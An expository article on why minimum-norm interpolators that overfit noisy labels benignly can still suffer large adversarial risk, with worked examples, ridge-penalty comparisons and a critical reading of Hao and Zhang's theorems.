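# Why models that fit noisy data and still predict well can be easy to attack: linear and kernel interpolation under adversarial perturbation

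## What are interpolation, benign overfitting and adversarial risk?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each an input with a label, so that the model can predict the labels of new inputs. Real labels contain noise because instruments drift and annotators make mistakes. Statistics textbooks have long warned that a model that reproduces every training label exactly will predict badly, because it fits the noise along with the pattern. Yet large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and still predict well on new data. This is called benign overfitting, and since about 2017 theorists have found much simpler models that also show it.

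A very small, carefully chosen change to an input can often make an accurate neural network give a wrong answer. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, credit the discovery of this weakness to Dalvi and colleagues for linear classifiers in 2004 and to Szegedy and colleagues for deep networks in 2013. It is hard to determine whether fitting noise exactly is one of the causes in a deep network, but in linear and closely related models, researchers can compute both the average error and the error under attack and compare them.

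### Exact fits with more features than samples

Linear regression predicts a number from d features by a weighted sum xᵀθ. Suppose the n training examples follow yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ* + ξᵢ, where θ* holds the true coefficients and the noise ξᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. When d < n, there is usually no θ with Xθ = y, and least squares finds the θ that minimizes the squared error. When d > n, infinitely many θ satisfy the equation. Each is an interpolator, a model that fits every training label exactly. Most interpolators predict very poorly, so accuracy on new data depends heavily on which one the fitting procedure selects.

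Ridge regression, the classical guard against overfitting, minimises (1/n)‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², where the penalty λ discourages large coefficients. Its solution is θ̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y. As λ shrinks to zero this tends to

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

the minimum-norm interpolator: among all exact fits, the one whose coefficient vector is shortest.

Gradient descent reaches the same vector without any penalty if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of this well-known fact. Each step adds to θ a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xθ), which is a linear combination of the training inputs, so descent converges to an exact fit that is also a linear combination of them. Any other exact fit differs from this one by some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every training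 input, and therefore to this fit, so by Pythagoras adding it lengthens the vector. Other algorithms may reach a different exact fit. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) points out that Adam, a standard optimiser in deep learning, selects in various regimes the exact fit whose largest coefficient in absolute value is smallest.

In classification, the labels are +1 or −1 and the prediction is the sign of xᵀθ. If some θ classifies every training point correctly, the data are separable, and the max-margin classifier is the shortest vector θ̂ that satisfies yᵢxᵢᵀθ̂ ≥ 1 for all i. The distance from its boundary to the nearest training point is 1/‖θ̂‖, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats maximum margin as the counterpart of minimum norm, since each selects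 one of infinitely many models with no training error.

Gradient descent also finds the special solution here, the max-margin classifier, but only in direction. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yxᵀθ)) per example, has no minimum at any finite θ on separable data, because scaling up a θ that separates the data always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that after t steps the coefficients equal θ̂ log t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. Their length grows without limit, while their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. As θ grows, the contribution to the gradient from points far from the boundary shrinks exponentially faster than the contribution from the nearest points. In the limit, the direction of θ is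 therefore a positive combination of the nearest points alone, which is the optimality condition for maximum margin. For almost all datasets the error in direction falls slowly, like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

Kernel regression extends the minimum-norm idea to nonlinear functions. It predicts with f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where the kernel K measures the similarity between two inputs. Common choices are the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖). Without a penalty, the weights are α = K⁻¹y, where K now denotes the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs. The resulting function fits every label and has the smallest norm of all such functions in the kernel's function space, so it is roughly the smoothest exact fit.

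Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, reviews experiments with such kernel interpolators on data in which coin flips replaced a fraction of the labels. Even with 80 per cent of the labels replaced, which makes about 40 per cent of them wrong in a two-class problem, the Laplace interpolator came very close to the lowest achievable test error. Classical theory bounds the test error by the training error plus a term for the complexity of the model class. Here the training error is zero, no classifier can get below 0.4 on equally noisy test labels, and a coin toss achieves 0.5. The complexity term would therefore have to lie between 0.4 and 0.5 for the bound to be both valid and informative, and Belkin knows of no general bound that tight.

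### Benign overfitting

If one keeps adding features to a minimum-norm regression, its test error typically climbs to a peak where exact fitting first becomes possible, at d = n, and then falls again. This is double descent. Hastie and colleagues derived the curve exactly for independent features of equal (unit) variance. Write γ = d/n, and let both d and n grow. The average squared error against the true function tends to

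σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and ‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

At the peak, only one model fits the data exactly, and it needs huge coefficients to fit the noise. With more features, smaller coefficients are enough, and the noise term falls to σ²/10 at γ = 11. But the other term rises towards ‖θ*‖², the error of a model that always predicts zero, because the n training inputs span a shrinking fraction of the space and the fit misses the part of θ* outside that span. So when the features have equal variances, there is a second descent, but prediction does not become near-optimal.

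Unequal variances can do better. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020, worked out when. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance of the inputs, that is, the variances along the principal directions. Set aside the k strongest directions and define two quantities for the rest:

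- the tail variance T = Σ sᵢ, summed over i > k;
- the effective rank R = T²/Σ sᵢ², summed over the same i.

If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, R is m; if a few of them dominate, R is much smaller. The theorem takes k to be the smallest index for which T/sₖ₊₁ is at least a certain constant times n. When that k is well below n, the noise in the labels adds to the average error an amount

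σ²(k/n + n/R),

up to constant factors, and Bartlett and colleagues prove this from above and from below. When no such k exists, the error stays above a constant multiple of σ² and overfitting does harm.

A rough calculation shows where the two parts come from. Along the k strong directions the model does ordinary regression, where noise adds the classical σ²k/n to the error. In the weak directions any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has squared length about T, so their contribution to XXᵀ is close to T times the identity. The ridge formula has nλ times the identity in the same place, so the weak features act as a ridge penalty of size T/n, even though none was added explicitly. They also absorb noise, which gives the coefficient along weak direction i a noise variance of about nsᵢσ²/T². A fresh input has variance sᵢ along that direction, so the expected squared error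 from this noise is the sum of sᵢ · nsᵢσ²/T² over the tail, which is σ²n/R. Each weak coefficient has a little noise, and on a fresh input these many small errors mostly cancel.

With 1,000 samples, 20 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.001, T = 100 and R = 100,000. Ignoring constants, noise adds about σ²(0.02 + 0.01) = 0.03σ² to the test error, even though the model fits the training noise exactly. The hidden ridge penalty is 0.1, so the fit shrinks the coefficients in the variance-1 directions by only about a tenth.

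In the example, a heavier tail would act as a larger penalty and shrink the fitted signal. The theorem therefore also requires the total variance to be small compared with n when the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the tail must contain many directions but little total variance. When the covariance is fixed and the dimension is infinite, very few spectra qualify. Among those that decay like i^(−α)·(ln i)^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues found overfitting benign only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. The leading eigenvalues can then decay arbitrarily fast, provided that a small, equal amount of variance is added in every direction.

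These results assume that the principal components of the input, after rescaling, are independent with light tails, and they concern the Euclidean norm. Barzilai and Shamir extended the analysis to other norms and recovered the same criteria in the Euclidean case. They also showed that when the features are suitably scaled random signs, the error of the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. Earlier work had shown benign overfitting for this method with Gaussian features. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on both the data and the fitting method.

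A geometric example from Belkin suggests how a classifier can have a low average error and still be easy to attack. The d + 1 training points sit at the corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). The true label is +1 everywhere, but one corner is wrongly labelled −1. A classifier that interpolates linearly between the corners then errs only inside a half-size copy of the simplex around the bad corner. This region takes up 2⁻ᵈ of the volume, or about one part in a million in 20 dimensions, so a random test point almost never lands there. But an adversary allowed to move points far enough could push every point of the simplex into the region, because none has to move more than half of the way towards the bad corner, whatever the dimension.

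### The worst error within a given radius

Standard risk is the average error on fresh, unperturbed inputs, measured against the true function. For squared loss, it is the mean of (xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ*)². For 0-1 loss, it is the probability that xᵀθ̂ and xᵀθ* have different signs. Adversarial risk, which many papers call robust risk, is the same average except that an adversary adds the most damaging perturbation δ of length at most ε to x before the model predicts. The bound ε is called the attack radius.

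For a linear model and squared loss one can solve the adversary's problem by hand. Let e = xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ* be the error at x. After the perturbation the model predicts xᵀθ̂ + δᵀθ̂, so the error becomes e + δᵀθ̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality δᵀθ̂ lies between −ε‖θ̂‖ and ε‖θ̂‖. The adversary reaches either end by pushing x along θ̂ or against it, and will choose the sign that matches e. The worst squared error is therefore

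(|e| + ε‖θ̂‖)².

The norm ‖θ̂‖ is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Hao and Zhang expand the square and average it to show that the adversarial risk is at least the standard risk plus ε² times the mean of ‖θ̂‖², and at most twice that sum. Accuracy and coefficient length therefore determine robustness in linear regression to within a factor of two. The many small coefficients that absorb noise in benign overfitting barely affect accuracy, because their errors cancel on a random input, but they contribute fully to the length. A model can therefore keep becoming more accurate on average while its adversarial risk grows without bound.

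The same identity holds for other attacks if the length of θ̂ is measured differently. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states it for an arbitrary norm, with errors measured against the labels. If the adversary must keep δ within ε in that norm, the dual norm of θ̂ replaces ‖θ̂‖. The dual norm is the largest value of vᵀθ̂ over all v of length at most one in the original norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. In the other common attack, usual for images, the adversary may change every feature by up to ε. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute coefficients, because the adversary can shift each feature in the direction that increases the error. This sum is much larger than the Euclidean length when a model spreads its weight over many features. With 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 each, the Euclidean length is 1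 and the sum is 100.

Under 0-1 loss, multiplying θ̂ by a positive factor changes neither the classifier's predictions nor their robustness. The classifier uses only the sign of xᵀθ̂, and an adversary can flip a correct prediction when |xᵀθ̂| < ε‖θ̂‖, that is, when x lies within ε of the decision boundary. Multiplying θ̂ by ten multiplies both sides of this inequality by ten. Under squared loss, it makes the same perturbation shift the prediction ten times as far. The unbounded growth of coefficients under logistic loss is therefore harmless in itself, and a proof that regression coefficients grow without bound does not by itself show that a classifier built from them is easy to attack. Showing that requires comparing ‖θ̂‖ with typical values of |xᵀθ̂|.

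### Attacks that change the true answer

So far the adversary could move x in any direction while the target stayed at xᵀθ*. Under this convention, which Hao and Zhang use, even the true function is not perfectly robust. If θ̂ = θ*, the error at x is zero but the worst squared error is ε²‖θ*‖², because moving x along θ* changes the correct answer while the risk still compares the prediction with the original target. Similarly, in classification, an adversary can change the true classifier's label for any input within ε of the true boundary, and the change counts as an error. Adversarial risk in this sense therefore has to be judged against the true function's own risk. Hao and Zhang keep this baseline finite by keeping the length of θ* finite, so a risk that diverges must come from the fit.

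Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, instead allow only consistent perturbations, which leave the true answer unchanged. For a linear target, this means δ must be perpendicular to θ*. A perfect model has zero adversarial risk under this definition. For Euclidean attacks, the derivation above still holds if ‖θ̂‖ is replaced by the length of the part of θ̂ perpendicular to θ*. For example, a model that halves every true coefficient is inaccurate, but a consistent attack cannot increase its error.

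This choice can change whether an interpolator counts as robust. With noiseless labels, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, so it is never longer than θ*. Hao and Zhang therefore count it as robust and attribute fragility to noise. But the projection usually points somewhat away from θ*. When the features have equal variance and there are twice as many features as samples, the part of the projection perpendicular to θ* is about half as long as θ*, and a consistent attack can exploit all of it. Accordingly, Donhauser and colleagues find that exact fitting can raise adversarial risk even when the labels are noiseless.

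## How does fitting noise make an accurate linear model fragile?

The minimum-norm interpolator depends linearly on the labels, and each label is a true value plus noise. The fitted coefficients are therefore a sum of two vectors:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

The first vector is the noiseless fit, which is never longer than θ*. The second vector, ν, appears only because the model also fits the noise.

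Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, work out what ν adds on average to the standard risk and to the squared length ‖θ̂‖². With Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and ⁺ for the pseudoinverse, the two amounts are

σ² tr[(XᵀX)⁺Σ] for the standard risk, and σ² tr[(XᵀX)⁺] for the squared length.

The noise's contributions to squared prediction error and to the squared length of the coefficient vector differ only by the factor Σ. A noise coefficient along a direction of variance sᵢ adds sᵢ times its square to the expected squared error on random inputs, but adds its full square to the squared length. Noise stored in directions of very small variance therefore makes the vector much longer while barely reducing accuracy.

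### Where the fitted noise sits

Let wᵢ be the part of training input i that lies in the weak directions. As in the earlier calculation, these parts have squared length close to T and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

This makes it easy to fit noise. To reproduce the noise ξᵢ in label i, the model adds (ξᵢ/T)wᵢ to its coefficients. At training input i this changes the prediction by (ξᵢ/T)‖wᵢ‖², which is about ξᵢ, and at the other training inputs it changes very little. Apart from a small share that the strong directions absorb, ν is therefore close to

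(ξ₁w₁ + … + ξₙwₙ)/T.

Because the wᵢ are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of the sum is approximately the sum of the squared lengths. Each squared length is ξᵢ²·T/T², so the total is about nσ²/T. The same stored noise adds only the usual nσ²/R to the standard risk.

Each noisy label thus adds about σ²/R to the standard risk and about σ²/T to the squared length, which is R/T times as much. If the tail consists of m equal directions of variance s, then R = m and T = ms, so this ratio is 1/s. Making the weak directions weaker and more numerous, with T fixed, lowers the standard risk but does not change the length. The strong directions together add σ²k/n to the risk, but each adds only about σ²/(nsᵢ) to the squared length.

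A random input is almost perpendicular to every wᵢ, so the stored noise barely affects its prediction. An adversary can give the input a component along ν, towards the training inputs whose labels were too high and away from those whose labels were too low. Hao and Zhang give the same explanation for the fragility. They credit Shamir with observing that low standard risk depends on tail features being perpendicular, and argue that the worst perturbation destroys this property.

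In the weak directions, fitted noise typically causes an error of √(nσ²/R), while an attack of radius ε shifts the prediction by about ε√(nσ²/T). An attack of radius √(T/R) is therefore enough to shift the prediction by about as much as the typical error, whatever the noise level and sample size. If the weak directions all have variance s, this radius is √s, the standard deviation of a single weak feature.

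### An example with 10,000 weak directions

Suppose a model is fitted to n = 100 samples with Gaussian inputs and noise variance σ² = 1. One strong direction has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Another 10,000 directions each have variance 1/10,000 and a true coefficient of 0. Then T = 1 and R = 10,000.

The standard risk has three sources:

- Noise in the strong coefficient adds about σ²k/n = 0.01.
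- Noise in the weak coefficients adds about nσ²/R = 0.01.
- The weak directions act as a ridge penalty of T/n = 0.01, which shrinks the strong coefficient from 1 to about 0.99 and adds 0.0001.

The total is about 0.02. The true values have variance 1, so the model captures 98 per cent of their variation even though it fitted 100 labels in which noise and signal are equally large.

If the wᵢ are treated as exactly perpendicular, the squared length of ν is about nσ²/T = 100. This approximation is good, since a limiting formula for features of equal variance, which Ribeiro and Schön take from Hastie and colleagues, gives 101 for the weak directions alone. Including the strong direction lowers this by about 1 and the true coefficient adds about 1, so ‖θ̂‖² is about 101.

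If the adversary can move each input by up to ε = 0.1, about 7 per cent of a typical input's length of 1.4, the model's adversarial risk is the average of (|e| + ε‖θ̂‖)². This is the sum of the standard risk of 0.02, a cross term of about 0.22, and ε²‖θ̂‖² = 1.01, which comes to about 1.25. The accurate model therefore does worse under this attack than a model that always predicts zero, which has an adversarial risk of 1. The true function has an adversarial risk of 0.01 at the same radius.

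Each weak coefficient is about 0.1 in size, and each weak feature is typically about 0.01. On a random input, the model adds up 10,000 products of size 0.001 with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.1. The adversary shifts each weak feature by only about 0.001, a tenth of its natural variation, but always in the direction of the coefficient's sign. The 10,000 changes of about 0.0001 then add up to 1, one standard deviation of the true value.

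The attack hardly changes the correct answer, because the true coefficient lies along the strong direction and the attack moves the input by only 0.01 along it. If the adversary may use only consistent perturbations, which leave the correct answer unchanged, it has to give up this component, but the interpolator's adversarial risk barely falls.

The gap between standard and adversarial risk widens with more data if n samples come with n² weak directions, each of variance 1/n². The example above is the case n = 100. As n grows, T remains 1, the standard risk is about 2/n, and the squared length is about n. With 10,000 samples, the standard risk is about 0.0002, while the adversarial risk at the same radius is about 100.

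### Hao and Zhang's theorem for exact fits

Hao and Zhang prove that the same thing happens throughout the benign regime, unless the noise is very small. They keep Bartlett and colleagues' assumptions about the inputs and allow the covariance to change with n. They also assume that the true coefficient vector has finite length and that its coordinates along the principal directions, θᵢ*, have independent random signs. Both risks are averages over these signs and the label noise.

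Their Theorem 1 assumes that four quantities tend to zero as n grows:

- k/n, the cost of noise in the strong directions;
- n/R, the cost of noise in the weak directions;
- Σ sᵢθᵢ*² over i > k, the part of the signal that lies in the weak directions, where the model learns little;
- (T/n)² Σ θᵢ*²/sᵢ over i ≤ k, the error that arises because the hidden ridge penalty T/n shrinks the strong coefficients.

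It also assumes that the ratio of σ² to T/n grows without bound. Then the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk tends to zero in probability, while for any fixed ε > 0 its adversarial risk divided by ε² tends to infinity.

Adversarial risk is at least ε² times the mean squared length, so the proof only has to show that the mean squared length diverges. The noise contributes σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹], which is σ² times the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the weak directions alone produce an n × n matrix whose eigenvalues all lie within a constant factor of T, except with exponentially small probability. The k strong directions add a matrix of rank k, which can raise at most k eigenvalues above that range. At least n − k eigenvalues therefore remain below a constant times T. Each of them adds at least a constant times 1/T to the sum, so the squared length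 is at least a constant times nσ²/T. Hao and Zhang prove this bound with a longer argument that treats each direction separately and also covers ridge regression.

The bound diverges exactly when σ² is much larger than T/n, so the noise condition restates the conclusion. The theorem's substance is that benign overfitting makes this condition easy to meet. If the strong directions carry a fixed amount of signal and have bounded variance, T/n goes to zero under the fourth assumption, so any constant noise level is enough. Noise that shrinks as n grows is also enough if it shrinks more slowly than T/n.

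Lowering the noise variance in the example from 1 to T/n, which is 0.01, reduces the squared length to about 2 and the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 to about 0.024. With no noise, the adversarial risk is about 0.012, close to the true function's 0.01. Under Hao and Zhang's definition of adversarial risk, these figures support their view that the fragility comes from fitting noise.

They prove a parallel result for wide two-layer networks in the regime where a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes training. They also present their theorem as refuting the conjecture, which they trace to Bubeck and Sellke, that overparameterization should make such models more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar divergence for minimum-norm kernel fits.

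### Does a ridge penalty help?

The hidden penalty suggests an obvious remedy. Explicit ridge regression with penalty λ replaces T by T + nλ in the denominators, so the noise in the weak directions contributes about

nσ²T/(T + nλ)²

to the squared length. With nλ = 10 in the example, the denominator rises from 1 to 121 and the contribution falls from 100 to about 0.8. The model now reproduces only about one eleventh of the noise in each label. The strong coefficient shrinks as well, but only to 100/111, or about 0.90, because the data in that direction outweigh the penalty.

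The same approximations for other penalties give these values:

| nλ | ‖θ̂‖² | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 101 | 0.020 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 26 | 0.012 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In this example, the ridge model at nλ = 10 is slightly more accurate than the interpolator, and its adversarial risk is about twenty times lower. A lighter penalty would make the model even more accurate. At nλ = 100, the penalty removes half of the signal.

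The remedy works because the spectrum has a wide gap. A penalty of λ = 0.1 suppresses the noise because it is ten times the hidden penalty of 0.01, and it mostly spares the signal because it is only a tenth of the strong variance of 1. A penalty below T/n would achieve little. For every λ up to T/n, Hao and Zhang prove the same lower bound on adversarial risk as for the exact fit, a constant times nε²σ²/T.

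With such a gap, one can also drop the weak directions. Ordinary regression on the strong direction alone has a standard risk of about 0.01 and an adversarial risk of about 0.03, both lower than for ridge with nλ = 10. Hao and Zhang concede that truncation works when either the eigenvalues or the true coefficients decay quickly, but they object that the eigenvalues are generally not known well enough to choose the cut-off, and that practitioners rarely truncate large models. The first objection is weaker here than when the variances decline gradually, because one can see from the training inputs alone that one direction has far more variance than the rest.

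### What the trade-off theorem rules out

Hao and Zhang's Theorem 2 deals with gradual decline. It keeps the assumptions of Theorem 1 and adds a three-part condition, built on a quantity they call the cross effective rank:

Cⱼ = (Σ sᵢθᵢ*²)(Σ sᵢ)/(‖θ*‖² sⱼ₊₁²), with both sums over i > j.

Cⱼ is large when plenty of both signal and variance remain beyond direction j. Let M be the larger of k/n and n/R. The theorem requires Cⱼ to reach n√M at some index w smaller than k. Raising the penalty from the level of the weak eigenvalues to the level of a much larger eigenvalue must also multiply the error in the signal without limit. Finally, the noise must not overwhelm the signal in the directions up to w.

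Write R_std(λ) and R_adv(λ) for the standard and adversarial risk of ridge regression, with λ = 0 for the exact fit. Under these conditions, for every λ > 0 and ε > 0,

R_std(λ)/(‖θ*‖² R_std(0)) + R_adv(λ)/ε² → ∞

in probability.

The proof divides the penalties into ranges. If λ is at most T/n, the fitted noise makes the coefficients too long, as before. If λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue, the penalty shrinks every coefficient so much that the standard risk stays bounded away from zero. For λ between T/n and the eigenvalue s_w, Hao and Zhang show that the error in the signal times the squared length of the coefficients is at least a constant times σ²‖θ*‖²√M. If the length stays bounded, the standard risk is therefore at least of order σ²√M. Fitted noise adds only about σ²M to the standard risk of the exact fit, which is far less than σ²√M because M tends to zero. The second part of the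 condition covers cases where the exact fit's error comes mainly from the signal, as well as penalties between s_w and the largest eigenvalue.

The theorem doesn't cover the 10,000-direction example. There k = 1, so the index w would have to be 0, and C₀ is 2 while n√M is 10. The gap widens as the example grows, because C₀ stays at 2 and n√M increases like √n. Ridge regression with nλ = √n then has a standard risk of about 2/n, the same as the exact fit, and a squared length of about 2.

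Even where the theorem applies, its first term measures the standard risk of ridge regression relative to that of the exact fit, which itself tends to zero. The term can therefore diverge even if ridge regression's standard risk also tends to zero, as long as it does so more slowly. In their abstract, Hao and Zhang make the stronger claim that, under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both risks small. Theorem 2 does not imply this, and one of their two examples illustrating its conditions is a counterexample.

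In that example the eigenvalues are sᵢ = i^(−(1+1/√n)), the squared coefficients are θᵢ*² = 1/(i log²(i+1)), and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). Then k and T are of order √n, and R is of order n^(3/2). Hao and Zhang's upper bound on the standard risk holds for every penalty λ. At λ = n^(−1/4) it is of order 1/log² n, which tends to zero.

The length also stays bounded. Ridge regression never makes the signal part longer than θ*. The noise part has mean squared length at most σ² tr(XXᵀ)/(nλ)². The total variance of the inputs is about √n, so tr(XXᵀ) is about n^(3/2). Since (nλ)² is also n^(3/2), the bound is of order σ² = n^(−1/4), which goes to zero. In the limit, the adversarial risk is therefore no higher than ε²‖θ*‖², the adversarial risk of the true function.

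Making ridge regression robust slows its learning in this example. The exact fit has standard risk of order 1/(√n log² n), while Hao and Zhang's lower bound for ridge regression with λ = n^(−1/4) is of order 1/(n^(1/4) log² n). The ridge risk is therefore larger by a factor that grows at least like n^(1/4), which is about 32 at a million samples, up to constant factors. When eigenvalues and coefficients decay slowly, no ridge penalty can both match the exact fit's rate of convergence and keep adversarial risk bounded, but a slower rate can be compatible with robustness.

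## How do dimension, covariance spectrum and the type of attack change the outcome?

Fitting the noise exactly adds about σ²(k/n + n/R) to the standard risk and about nσ²/T to the squared length of the coefficient vector. The effective rank R doesn't depend on the units of the inputs, but the tail variance T does. The attack radius ε also depends on these units, so ε = 0.1 may be a large attack in one set of units and a negligible one in another.

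Multiplying every input by 100 in the earlier example, which has 100 samples and 10,000 weak directions, leaves the fitted model's predictions unchanged but makes its coefficients 100 times smaller. The standard risk is still about 0.02, but the squared length of the coefficient vector drops from 101 to 0.0101. An attack of radius 0.1, which previously raised the adversarial risk to 1.25, now adds only about 0.002 to the standard risk. Raising the adversarial risk to 1.25 again takes an attack of radius 10. Ribeiro and Schön state the general rule that dividing the inputs by some number changes the adversarial error exactly as multiplying the attack radius by that number would.

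### Six spectra compared

In the first two rows of the table, one strong direction carries a signal of variance 1, and d is much larger than n. These two rows differ only in the units of the inputs. In the third row, all directions have variance 1 and d/n stays fixed at γ > 1. The fourth and fifth rows use the two spectra that Hao and Zhang take from Bartlett and colleagues, with Hao and Zhang's signal and noise. The last row applies a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues about eigenvalues that decay exponentially down to a small constant floor. The floor has a total variance of n·e^(−√n), spread over n² directions. The first two rows give leading terms, and the last three give orders of magnitude without constants.

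| Variances of the inputs | σ² | T | R | Standard risk | ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of d, then d of 1 | fixed | d | d | σ²(1/n + n/d) | (1 + nσ²)/d |
| one of 1, then d of 1/d | fixed | 1 | d | σ²(1/n + n/d) | 1 + nσ² |
| d = γn, all of 1 | fixed | γn | γn | ‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) | ‖θ*‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) |
| i^(−(1+1/√n)) | n^(−1/4) | √n | n^(3/2) | 1/(√n log² n) | n^(1/4) |
| 1/i, up to i = exp(n^(3/4)) | 1/log n | n^(3/4) | n^(7/4) | 1/(n^(1/4) log³ n) | n^(1/4)/log n |
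| e^(−i) plus a floor | fixed | n·e^(−√n) | n² | σ²/√n | σ²e^(√n) |

For the spectrum 1/i, Hao and Zhang print R = n^(3/2), but their own definition gives n^(7/4). The correction doesn't affect their argument.

Overfitting is benign in every row except the third, but the lengths behave very differently. In Hao and Zhang's two examples they diverge slowly. Increasing the sample size from 10,000 to 100 million multiplies the squared length by about ten in the fourth row and about five in the fifth. At 10,000 samples in the fourth row, the fitted noise contributes about 10 to the squared length, and the true function's squared length is a little over 3. An attack of fixed radius therefore harms the interpolator only about four times as much as it does the true function. Hao and Zhang describe their lower bound nσ²/T as growing faster than nσ², which would require T to shrink, but T grows in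 both examples.

In the last row, the squared length is of order 22,000σ² with 100 samples, and with 400 samples it is 22,000 times larger than that. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem allows such a low floor because the standard risk depends on the floor only through k, the number of directions that stand out above it, and k grows just logarithmically as the floor drops. The squared length, however, is inversely proportional to the floor.

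### Attacks in proportion to the input

A fixed attack radius is hard to interpret when the input norm grows. In *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024) call an attack small if the ratio of its radius to the average input norm tends to zero as the dimension grows. Using this ratio also makes the comparison above independent of the choice of units.

Let V be the total variance of the inputs, so that a typical input has length √V, and let the adversary move each input by a fraction c of that length. Then ε² = c²V, and the fitted noise adds about

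ε² · nσ²/T = c²nσ² · V/T

to the adversarial risk, leaving aside the smaller cross term. Since V is at least T, the cost is at least about c²nσ², and it stays close to that value when the weak directions hold most of the variance. Neither the scale of the inputs nor the number of weak directions matters any longer. With 10,000 samples and σ² = 1, an adversary who moves inputs by one per cent of their typical length adds at least about 1 to the squared error.

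The same attack costs the true function c²V‖θ*‖². The ratio of the two costs is

nσ²/(T‖θ*‖²),

which depends neither on the radius nor on the units. It equals nσ² in both of the first two rows of the table, so by this measure the two are equally fragile. In the isotropic row, where all variances are equal, the exact ratio is σ²/((γ − 1)‖θ*‖²). With σ² = ‖θ*‖² and ten times as many features as samples, that is one ninth. The interpolator as a whole has only about a fifth of the true function's squared length, but it is also slightly less accurate than a model that always predicts zero.

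The comparison also shows that Hao and Zhang's premise that the true function is robust depends on how the attack radius scales. In their two examples, the typical input length grows like n^(1/4) and n^(3/8), so a fixed radius shrinks relative to the input. If the radius grows in proportion to the input length, the true function's adversarial risk diverges, like √n in the first example and n^(3/4) in the second. The interpolator's risk is still larger, by a factor that grows like n^(1/4) in the first example and n^(1/4)/log n in the second.

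### Adding features at a fixed sample size

Ribeiro and Schön approach the problem from the other side: they fix the number of samples and add features. Write R_std for the standard risk and N for the dual norm of the coefficients. They use a slightly tighter form of the factor-of-two bound:

R_std + ε²N² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R_std + εN)².

With isotropic features, the squared length of the minimum-norm fit peaks at d = n and then falls like n/d. Ribeiro and Schön prove a version of this for finite samples, for inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction. The adversarial risk therefore shows double descent too. Their simulation uses 300 samples, ‖θ*‖² = 2, σ² = 1 and ε = 2. Measured against the true function, the adversarial risk is bounded between 13 and 20 with half as many features as samples, and between 3.2 and 6.2 with ten times as many. The standard risk is 1 in the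 first case and 1.9 in the second.

They attribute the improvement to the minimum-norm rule, which selects smoother functions as the number of features grows. But with isotropic features, the function gets smoother because the model learns less and moves closer to one that always predicts zero. The zero model's adversarial risk in this simulation is 2, while the interpolator's is at least 2 + 6/γ + 5/(γ − 1), which exceeds 2 at every γ > 1.

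The effect of a given attack radius also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Each feature has variance 1, so the typical input length grows like √d, and at 3,000 features a radius of 2 is under 4 per cent of that length. Ribeiro and Schön therefore repeat the analysis with inputs divided by √d, which keeps their typical length constant. As d grows, the squared length of the coefficients then levels off at n(‖θ*‖² + σ²) instead of tending to zero, where θ* still denotes the coefficients before rescaling. This limit rises with the number of training samples n, and they point out that more data can make the fitted model easier to attack.

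Correlation between features has a similar effect. If every pair of features has correlation ρ, all but one of the principal directions have variance 1 − ρ. In Ribeiro and Schön's limiting formulas, the noise contributes σ²/(γ − 1) to the standard risk for any ρ, but σ²/((γ − 1)(1 − ρ)) to the squared length. A correlation of one half therefore doubles the noise's contribution to the squared length without changing its contribution to the standard risk.

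In their most realistic model, twenty latent variables determine the label, up to noise of variance 0.1, and each observed feature is a noisy mixture of the twenty. Additional features now help because they average out the measurement noise. With n = 200 samples, the standard risk keeps falling as the number of features d grows past n, and it becomes much lower than it was with fewer features than samples. The adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks of radius 0.1 also falls.

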